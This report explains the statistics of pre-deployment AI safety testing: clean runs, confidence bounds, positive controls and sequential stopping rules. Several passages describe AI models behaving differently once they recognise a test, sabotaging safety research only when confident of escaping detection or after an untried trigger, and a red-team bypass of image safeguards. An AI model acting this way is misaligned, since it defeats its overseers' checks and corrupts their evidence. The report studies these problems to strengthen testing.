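# When pre-deployment AI safety testing is enough: whether further trials would change the finding

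## What a safety finding claims and how more trials can change it

Pre-deployment safety testing checks an AI model for harmful outputs and dangerous capabilities before its release. The developer does most of this testing, with some done by outside specialists and government institutes. Testers might send the model several hundred requests for help with crimes, score each answer as safe or unsafe, and count the unsafe answers as failures. The developer uses the count to reach a finding, for instance that the model complies with fewer than one such request in a hundred. It then bases a verdict on the finding, such as "safe to release". Testers run few trials compared with the use that follows, which raises the question of whether more trials would have changed the finding.

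Much of the evidence comes from two methods, benchmark tests and red-teaming. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British online-safety regulator, describes a benchmark test as the same fixed list of prompts given to every model, usually with automatic scoring. In red-teaming, testers deliberately attack one particular model and change their prompts as results come in. If prompts that begin "tell me a story about" tend to produce harmful text, they write more of them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) makes a similar division between fixed tests, which the company uses to measure known risks, and adversarial auditing, which it uses to stress-test the model.

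*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four purposes for red-teaming: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, bringing in expert knowledge, and getting an assessment from people outside the company. None of these requires measuring how often attacks succeed, and red-teaming did not begin as a way to do so. For example, red-teamers testing the speech functions of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and a handful of recordings was enough to show this. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers increasingly report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge scored as successful, and use it to claim that one system is safer than another. Red-teaming then has to serve as both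 a search for faults and a measurement, and further trials affect each differently.

### What limits the number of trials

Money, staff and release dates all limit how much testing a developer can do. No company publishes the full cost of a red-teaming exercise, but Ofcom collected what some have disclosed. Meta used 350 people on Llama 2. OpenAI had 50 experts spend 10 to 40 hours each on GPT-4 over six months, apparently at about $100 an hour. Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers $15 to $20 an hour over eight months. On these figures, the GPT-4 experts earned $50,000 to $200,000 in total, which suggests that qualified people and time were scarcer than money for wages. Staff are still scarce in late 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that this outside evaluator will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to cover training, evaluations and internal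 use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter evidence requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), proposes a legal minimum of 10 days of testing, perhaps rising to 90, before a company may use a new model internally for anything else. One reason it gives is that more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out in short periods, such as those that involve memory, long tasks or swarms of agents.

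Test results can also become outdated. Ahmad and colleagues warn that developers often change a model after the red team has finished, so a risk found during testing may later have grown or disappeared. Testers therefore cannot simply pool trials from successive versions of a model into one large sample.

### The basic terms, on a small example

A trial is one run of a test that ends in a scored outcome, and a report should always state what counts as one run. An item is one test prompt or task, and a repeat is one of several trials of the same item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's laboratory, shows how easy it is to confuse items with trials. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Four in 328 is therefore a rate per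 item. The report doesn't give enough information to calculate the rate per answer, which matters because users receive individual answers.

In a campaign, each probe depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur counts a hundred such probes by one expert as a single trial, because they are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires restarting the whole procedure with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

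Suppose testers send a model 100 different prompts from one large pool, collect one answer to each, and see no failures. Evaluators call this a clean run. The testers then send one more prompt, and the model fails. Several standard quantities describe what has changed.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that comes from a method which, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, would cover the true rate at least 95% of the time. The guarantee belongs to the method, and no probability attaches to the single range in hand. A 95% credible interval does contain the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and a prior, which is the set of probabilities that the evaluator gave to the possible rates before the trials. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. If the hypotheses are failure rates of 2% and 1%, the clean run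 has a likelihood ratio of

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{100} \approx 0.36.$$

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the trials.

| Quantity | 0 failures in 100 | 1 failure in 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0% | 0.99% |
| Upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval | 2.95% | 4.61% |
| Upper end of the one-sided 95% credible interval, all rates equally likely beforehand | 2.92% | 4.57% |
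| The same, with a prior whose average is 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.43% |
| Likelihood ratio, a rate of 2% against a rate of 1% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the 2% rate, from even prior odds | 27% | 42% |

The optimistic prior in the fourth row (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999) put 95% of its probability below 0.30% before any trials. The hundred clean trials lowered that bound only to 0.27%, so an evaluator who reports 0.27% is mostly reporting the prior.

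A failure is twice as probable at a 2% failure rate as at 1%, so observing one doubles the likelihood ratio, but the ratio stays below 1. One failure in 101 trials is still fewer than we would expect at a 2% rate, so the record as a whole remains weak evidence for the lower rate. Kaur finds the same with 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, where exactly one harmful output is about seven times more probable under the lower rate.

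### Four kinds of finding

Whether that 101st trial matters depends on what the testers meant to claim.

Testers may claim only that a failure is possible, meaning that someone can get this model to produce this harm. One verified failure is enough to show this, however many safe answers follow. The failure must be verified because automatic scorers make mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes one exercise in which most of the responses scored as successful attacks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. A clean run cannot show that the failure is impossible, since a model that fails once in a million trials will pass 100 trials without a failure 99.99% of the time. Kaur therefore puts the likelihood ratio of a clean run, for "capable" against "incapable", at close to 1. The ratio would change if the testers knew how often their procedure elicits the behaviour from models capable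 of it, but their argument would then rest on a rate.

A rate finding is a claim about how often the failure happens, and it is incomplete without the prompts, the procedure and the scoring. Kaur argues that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling method, so changing any of the other four can change the number while the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the observed rate, which is an estimate, from the true rate over all the attacks that the threat model covers. Further trials draw the estimate towards the true rate for the procedure in use, and each new outcome has less effect as the run gets longer. After 10,000 trials, one more failure raises the observed rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

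Often the developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. If the rule requires the upper end of the confidence interval in the table to be below that limit, then with a limit of 3% the model passes after 100 trials and fails after 101. The extra trial doesn't change the verdict with a limit of 5%, where the model passes both times, or 1%, where it fails both times. The number of trials needed to tell whether the rate is below the limit therefore depends on how far apart the two are. *CORE-RL* (2026), a preprint on testing control policies trained by trial and error, reports that this number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

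The most ambitious claim is one of coverage, that the testers have found every kind of failure. A large number of trials can be badly misleading about this. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's work with crowdworkers, which produced 38,961 attacks. Some of those workers, short of time, kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there, and areas that are harder to attack may have gone completely untested. An evaluator could use such data to estimate the failure rate in the easy area very precisely and still learn nothing about the others. Feffer and colleagues add that it is often impossible to list all the ways a model can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that a lack of identified risks does not mean that the risks are low. In the small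 example, if the failure on trial 101 is of a kind nobody had seen before, that is a reason to think the search was unfinished.

### Three ways in which a finding changes

Chance alone can make a short run misleading. If a thousand teams test the same model in the same way, each running 100 independent trials, and the model's true failure rate is 1%, about 366 teams will see no failures and could report a clean run. About 370 will see one failure, and 264 will see two or more. This sampling noise shrinks slowly as trials accumulate. The standard error of an observed rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent trials, so making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many trials. Intervals calculated from the trial results account for sampling noise but not for the other two sources of change.

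A longer search can also turn up something that the earlier trials had no chance of showing. Ahmad and colleagues recount that red-teamers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E discovered "visual synonyms", a way round the safeguards against sexually explicit pictures, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Rerunning prompts that the safeguards already blocked would probably not have revealed this method. Some failures need a longer trial to show up, rather than more trials of the same length. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use; a model can answer well at first and give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research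 Priorities* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of interacting AI agents, whose failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to produce in a laboratory. Discoveries like these change a safety finding abruptly, and the width of a confidence interval does not indicate whether one is coming.

Finally, testing the same model differently may give a different result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome can change significantly with the red team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave well because they are being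 watched. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective made a large one. A correct statement of the objective and an incorrect one shifted the success rate in opposite directions. Ten thousand more trials with either wording would have given a very precise rate for that wording, but the gap between the tests and real use could have remained.

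A finding is stable if more trials of the same kind would leave it unchanged. It is correct if it matches how the model behaves under the conditions the finding covers.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat reliability (how much an estimate varies from sample to sample) and validity (whether it measures the intended thing) as separate problems, and they consider validity the more neglected in red-teaming. They give the deliberately silly example of a test that scores a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". With more trials, testers could estimate the rate of such responses more precisely, but the test would still not be a valid measure of undesirable responses.

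## What a run without failures shows

Testers who see no failures have an observed failure rate of zero, which is a poor estimate of the true rate. Engineers who certify components have the same problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that the standard estimate assigns zero probability to any failure not yet observed, which is inadequate for anyone who has to be cautious. A run without failures does make high failure rates implausible, though, and an evaluator can calculate which rates it makes implausible.

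### The rule of three

Suppose a model's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent. Each trial passes with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the rate were 5%, a clean run of 100 trials would happen only 0.6% of the time, so testers who get one can fairly dismiss that rate. At a rate of 1% it would happen 37% of the time, and they can't. The conventional cut-off is the rate at which the clean run would have had a 5% chance:

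$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$, which needs no calculator.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of it in 1995, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They recommended the rule for more than 30 trials, though even with 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact answer of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death. The upper bounds ranged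 from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on one series.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests that many evaluators use. If a model fails none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/520}$, or 0.57%, which is about one failure in 174 requests (the rule of three gives 0.58%). The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and a clean run on it gives a bound of 0.14%, or about one in 701. About four times as many trials thus lower the bound to about a quarter. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, and the bound for 520 trials rises to 0.88%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 520 trials is 0.71%, so a report should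 state which kind of interval it uses.

The lower end of the interval is zero after any run without failures, however long. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a major limitation, because testers may need an enormous number of samples to see a rare harmful output and raise the lower end above zero.

### Why the upper bound is not an estimate

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example concerned a contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's, so the report could not show that the new agent was as safe. But few radiologists would have taken 1.8% as their best guess of the risk.

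Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reworked the example with a prior whose average was the old agent's risk and which put 95% of its probability below five times that risk. After the 167 patients, their average estimate was 0.022% and the upper end of their one-sided 95% credible interval was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. They also tried a range of priors meant to express no opinion, and got upper ends from almost zero to 1.8%. With no failures in the data, no prior is neutral, and Winkler and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose one deliberately and report the whole range of probabilities that results. A developer that has measured its previous model's failure rate could build a prior from it, if the new model is similar enough for the old rate to be informative.

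They also show that using a cautious upper bound for a test's false-positive rate can lead people to underestimate a risk. One author's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctors had used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, they would have put the chance that she had the disorder at about 2%. The average of the authors' own distribution gave 5%. An evaluator could make the same mistake when an automatic monitor raises its first alarm after thousands of runs without one, because overestimating the false-alarm rate makes real danger seem less likely.

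*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose testers run 520 clean trials in each of ten categories of harm. The ten separate bounds add up to 5.7%, but the 95% bound on the sum of the ten rates is only about 0.58%. If all ten rates were near their individual bounds, the trials would almost certainly have produced at least one failure.

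### How far a clean run should shift a belief

Developers usually want to choose between an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one. Kaur writes $p_u$ for the unacceptable rate and $p_s$ for the acceptable one, and sets $p_s = r\,p_u$. Most of the paper's figures use $r = 0.5$, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then

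$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

and an evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the unacceptable rate by it.

A run of 520 trials without a failure is 0.073 times as likely if the failure rate is 1% as if it is 0.5%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the higher one at 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. A clean run is weaker evidence about rarer failures because it is likely at both of the lower rates.

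To find how many trials would shift the odds by a chosen factor $\tau$ (0.1 for a tenfold reduction), set $\Lambda_0 \le \tau$ and solve for $n$:

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln \tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

Kaur tabulates the results for four values of the unacceptable rate, along with the number of trials needed to limit false certification. False certification occurs when a model with the unacceptable rate happens to produce a clean run, which has probability $(1-p_u)^n$.

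| What the clean run should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the unacceptable rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Hold false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The second row is the rule of three in reverse, since 3 divided by 1% is 300. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is enough for the first three rows at a failure rate of 1% but for none of them at 0.1%. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would have a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that fails on one in ten thousand would have a 95% chance.

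A false certification rate of 5% means that a model with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The chance that a model with a clean run is unsafe can be higher. An evaluator who began at even odds between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% should still give the higher rate an 18% chance after 299 clean trials. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% completes 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, so a developer that requires a clean run will reject most acceptable models unless their failure rates are far below the limit.

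Comparing two models takes far more trials. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. A suite can therefore be large enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 1% but much too small to show that the model is safer than its predecessor.

### Rates too low for a clean run to settle

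Any developer can afford only so many trials. If that maximum is $N_{\max}$, the sample-size formula can be solved for the rate instead:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the maximum. If the developer asks only that a clean run halve the odds, $p_{\min}$ is 0.0014%, or about one failure in 72,000 trials. Below that rate, no clean run within that limit can halve the odds, whatever prompts the testers choose. For a clean run to cut the odds a hundredfold, the failure rate has to be at least about one in 11,000.

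Kaur argues that if the failure rate in a category is below $p_{\min}$, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for that category and find other evidence. Kaur doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless for biological or chemical weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic, because nobody has good measurements of how often models fail in those categories. A stricter scoring rule could also help. If the judge counts borderline answers as failures, the rate goes up and may become high enough for testing to detect. But the finding is then about borderline answers, and the developer still has to show what they imply about the fully harmful ones.

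Kaur also works out when a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure in a run of the same length. The likelihood ratio for one failure in $n$ trials is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

Kaur measures the strength of evidence by the size of the ratio's logarithm. The two results are equally strong at a rate of about

$$p^{\times} \approx \frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)},$$

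which for 520 trials and $r = 0.5$ is 0.13%. Below this crossing rate the failure is the stronger evidence. As the rate gets lower, the ratio for a clean run approaches 1 and the ratio for one failure approaches 2.

Above the crossing rate, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure, but the two results conflict only over a narrow range. When the higher rate is 1%, Kaur reports that a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the lower rate, however, the clean run by a factor of about 14 and the failure by about 7. A failure is evidence for the higher rate only when that rate is below twice the crossing rate, or 0.27%. At 0.2%, for example, a clean run reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.7, and one failure increases them by a factor of 1.2.

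### Setting the threshold from costs

The table leaves open how large a shift in the odds a developer should demand. Kaur derives it from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly, and let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Releasing has the lower expected cost when the odds after testing are at most $1/L$. Those odds are $O_0\Lambda_0$, so the clean run has to satisfy

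$$\Lambda_0 \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who begins at even odds, needs $\tau = 0.01$. This value, in the bottom row of the table, requires 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. If the regulator raises the ratio to a thousand, the requirement at 1% grows only to 1,372 trials, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The failure rate has a much larger effect, since a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials.

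The prior can matter more than either. Suppose a developer is already 99% sure that its model is safe and accepts the cost ratio of one hundred. Then $\tau$ is 0.99, and two clean trials are enough at a rate of 1%. If the developer were slightly more confident, the formula would require no trials. The formula is correct, but it gives developers a reason to be confident in advance, so the prior needs as much scrutiny as the test results.

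The two-way split between safe and unsafe is also artificial here. In the same use, a model that fails 1% of the time does about twice as much harm as one that fails 0.5% of the time. Unless some legal or practical limit lies between the two rates, it is hard to see why releasing the first should count as a hundred times as bad as a delay while releasing the second counts as no harm at all. This weighting is easier to defend when the hypotheses are further apart, say 1% and 0.01%.

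### Whether the test can tell safe models from unsafe ones

So far the two hypotheses have been failure rates on a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the argument to any procedure, including red-teaming by experts. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the procedure elicits the harm from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it appears to do so from an acceptable one. If $n$ independent repetitions find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

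$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign, counted as one trial, reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. If unsafe models fail 0.1% of benchmark prompts and acceptable ones fail 0.05%, testers would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same reduction. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur has not measured them for any real procedure, but they show why a few skilled attempts can provide more evidence than thousands of routine prompts.

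Now suppose the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model. Failure is then equally unlikely with either kind, so the ratio is exactly 1 and an unsuccessful campaign is no evidence of which kind the testers have. This could happen if the automatic scorer raised false alarms on harmless answers, or if the attack extracted only information that any model would give. If the success rates are 90% against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones, five unsuccessful campaigns reduce the odds less than one did in the first example. Kaur concludes that an attack success rate is the wrong measure of a red team, since it does not show how often the same attack would succeed against a safe model.

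*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) follows the philosopher of science Karl Popper in treating a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive severe tests; a count of successes is not enough. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A hundred prompts that almost any model would refuse are not a severe test, even though they produce a run without failures and a reasonably narrow confidence interval.

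### What a positive control adds

Testers can find out whether a procedure would have caught an unsafe model by trying it on a positive control. This is a model known to have the capability or fault in question, for instance because the developer trained it that way. The share of runs in which the procedure catches the control is an estimate of $q_1$. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this share, and that without it nobody can say how much evidence a null result provides.

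The control needs enough runs of its own. If a procedure catches it in nine runs out of ten, the estimate of $q_1$ is 90%, but the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is only 61%. If $q_0$ is 10%, an unsuccessful run against the new model divides the odds of danger by 9 using the estimate, but by only 2.3 using the lower bound. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because testers need models that they already know to be acceptable. Where there is no estimate, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which can understate but not overstate how well the procedure separates dangerous models from acceptable ones.

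Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial without it will fail to show that a drug is better than a placebo, but may make a drug seem no worse than an established one, since two treatments also look alike when neither has worked. The FDA warns that a company trying to show only that its drug is no worse may have much less incentive to prevent errors that hide differences, such as patients not taking their medicine or the wrong choice of patients.

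A developer hoping for a clean run is in the second company's position. Weak prompts, a lenient scorer or a badly configured tool make the result it wants more likely. The FDA's remedy is evidence that similar past trials reliably detected effective drugs, and a check that the new trial was conducted in the same way. In AI testing, this would mean trying the procedure on a positive control and then using the same prompts, tools, effort and scoring on the new model. A procedure's success on a control gives little reason to trust a hurried repeat by a team with fewer resources.

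In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in simulated research jobs at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs. People read some of the flagged transcripts and judged each of those to be a false alarm, so the team concluded that no model had sabotaged the research. But without a confirmed case of sabotage, the team found the grader hard to tune and had to rely on human readers. A model trained to sabotage research would have provided such cases and let the team measure how many the grader and the readers missed.

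Such a control would still not have removed the team's main doubt. Souly and colleagues say they might not catch a model with a tendency to sabotage, because it might act only when it was very confident of escaping detection, or after some trigger they had not tried. When asked, the models could often tell the sabotage tests from real use. A control that sabotages at every opportunity is easier to catch than a model that waits for a safe moment, so its detection rate would overstate the chance of catching a model that waits. Kaur makes the same point about any model that behaves differently once it infers that it is under test. The control has to be hard to catch in the ways the testers fear, and they may not know what those are. Souly and colleagues therefore describe their clean result as only initial evidence.

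### How far the argument holds

Kaur writes of the preprint that "the mathematics is elementary", credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the underlying bound and claims no mathematical novelty. Anyone can check the figures with a calculator, but the inputs to the formulas deserve doubt.

Assuming a difference larger than 50% between the two rates reduces the sample sizes by about half at most, but a much smaller difference raises them sharply. To cut the odds of a 1% rate tenfold, testers need 458 clean trials if the alternative is 0.5%, 255 if it is 0.1%, and 230 if it is a model that never fails. Very rare failures therefore remain out of reach of testing even under the most favourable assumption. If the alternative is 0.9%, testers need 2,281 clean trials. The crossing rate depends more on the assumed difference. For 520 trials, it nearly doubles, to about 0.25%, when the acceptable rate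 is a tenth of the unacceptable one. If the alternative is a model that never fails, there is no crossing rate, because one verified failure refutes that hypothesis.

The failure rates at the top of the table are also assumptions. Kaur admits that there are few published estimates for leading models, and defends only the broad conclusion that current benchmarks are adequate at a rate of 1% and inadequate at 0.01%. Because a developer does not yet know its model's failure rate, it is safer to choose the column by the highest rate that would be tolerable in use. If one failure in ten thousand would be too many, 520 trials without a failure are far too few, whatever the developer believes the true rate to be. The upper bound of 0.57% does not depend on the choice of column, which is a good reason to report it first.

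Both calculations require independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come from a small number of templates. Related prompts tend to pass or fail together, which makes a run without failures more likely at any given failure rate, so the table's numbers are too low. Kaur says an adaptive attack method would overturn the theorem about very low rates if the number of trials it needed grew more slowly than one over the failure rate. Kaur considers the existence of such a method the most important open question about the result.

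Kaur suspects that the more realistic departure from independence makes a run without failures weaker evidence of safety. If a model works out early on that it is being tested and decides to behave well throughout, every later answer depends on that decision. The testers may then collect 100,000 safe answers and learn little more than that the model recognised the test.

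## Stopping rules that decide between safe and unsafe

The calculations for clean runs assumed that testers chose the number of trials beforehand. In practice, testers see results as they arrive and may stop when they like them or continue when they don't. A stopping rule fixed in advance prevents this. Statisticians have designed rules that let testers check the results after every trial and still limit the chance of a wrong verdict.

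### Why repeated checks inflate the error rate

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model's failure rate is below 1%, using the upper end of an ordinary one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the model doesn't fail in the first 299 trials, that is enough. If it fails once, the developer can continue to 473 trials, and the upper end will still be below 1% if there are no more failures. With two failures the developer needs 628 trials, and with three it needs 773.

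Each of these numbers is correct for a developer who chose it beforehand, and gives a model with a true rate of exactly 1% a 5% chance of passing. A developer who tries them in turn, stopping only when the model passes, gives it four chances. It passes at 299 trials 5.0% of the time, at 473 a further 2.6%, at 628 a further 1.8%, and at 773 a further 1.4%. The total is 10.7%, more than twice the stated error rate, and it would rise further if the developer kept going.

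The false-positive rate rises with the number of checks. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies that compared two groups with no real difference between them. The simulated researchers checked the data up to 100 times, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, and reported a false difference in 37.6% of studies. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no difference. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated comparisons of two equally good systems and recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every batch. The first system was wrongly declared better 16.4% of the time, against 2.5% with a single planned check. With no limit on the number of checks, a false result becomes certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

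A developer who can schedule the checks in advance can easily limit the total error rate by dividing it among them. Five planned checks with a 1% error rate each have a total error rate of at most 5%. Clinical trials have used more efficient versions of this idea since the 1970s. Testers who don't know how many checks they will make need a different method.

### Wald's test of two failure rates

The statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 1% and 5%. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate against the lower starts at 1, and the tester updates it after every trial. A trial without a failure multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, and a failure multiplies it by 5.

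Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a model with the acceptable rate and $\beta$ the chance of accepting one with the unacceptable rate. Wald's rule is to reject the model when the ratio reaches $A$ and accept it when the ratio falls to $B$, where

$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both errors at 5%, $A$ is 19 and $B$ is 1/19. The number of clean trials needed to accept the model is

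$$n \ge \frac{\ln 19}{\ln(0.99/0.95)} \approx 71.4,$$

so 72 are enough. Since $\ln 5/\ln(0.99/0.95)$ is about 39, each failure costs about 39 further clean trials. A model that has failed once can still pass after 111 clean trials, and one that has failed twice after 150. The tester rejects a model that fails twice in the first 8 trials, three times in the first 48, or four times in the first 88.

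The rule of three requires only 59 or 60 clean trials to exclude a 5% failure rate. Wald's test requires 72 because a model can fail a trial and still pass the test. A model with a 5% failure rate completes 72 clean trials only 2.5% of the time, and the rest of the allowed error covers bad models that fail early but later pass by luck.

A fixed-length test with the same two error rates needs 181 trials and accepts a model with up to four failures. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test averages about 107 trials if the true failure rate is 1% and 64 if it is 5%. The real averages are somewhat higher, because the last trial usually carries the likelihood ratio past the boundary, but they are still well below 181.

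The guarantee covers models with failure rates at or below the lower rate, or at or above the higher one. A model with a failure rate of 2.5% has about an even chance of passing, and testing it takes longer on average than testing a model at either of those rates. A developer who considers 2.5% unacceptable should therefore set the higher rate lower, which requires more trials. To distinguish 1% from 2%, the tester needs 291 trials without a failure, and each failure adds another 68.

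### Betting against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe

Often the developer wants to refute the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least some limit, such as 1%, but has no specific alternative rate to test against it. An e-value measures the evidence against such a hypothesis as the winnings from a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and, before each trial, bets on the outcome at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

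A tester who bets as if the rate were $b$ multiplies the money by $(1-b)/0.99$ after a clean trial and by $b/0.01$ after a failure. If the true rate is $p$, the average multiplier is

$$(1-p)\,\frac{1-b}{0.99} + p\,\frac{b}{0.01}.$$

For any $b$ below 1%, this equals 1 when $p$ is 1% and is smaller when $p$ is higher. The usual threshold for rejecting the hypothesis at the 5% level is 20, or 1/0.05.

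| Rate the tester bets on | Clean trials to reach 20 | Further clean trials per failure | If the true rate is 0.1% | If the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 299 | No number is enough | 74% chance of success | 22% chance of success |
| 0.2% | 373 | About 200 | About 470 trials on average | No tendency to grow |
| 0.5% | 595 | About 138 | About 690 trials on average | About 1,940 trials on average |

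A bet on a failure rate of zero grows fastest during a clean run, but it loses everything at the first failure because it stakes nothing on failure. A bet on 0.2% needs 74 more clean trials than a bet on zero, but it does not lose everything at a failure. If the true rate is 0.5%, however, its losses from failures almost exactly cancel its gains from clean trials. A model with a 0.5% failure rate is well within the limit, and a tester who expects one should bet on 0.5% and plan for about 2,000 trials.

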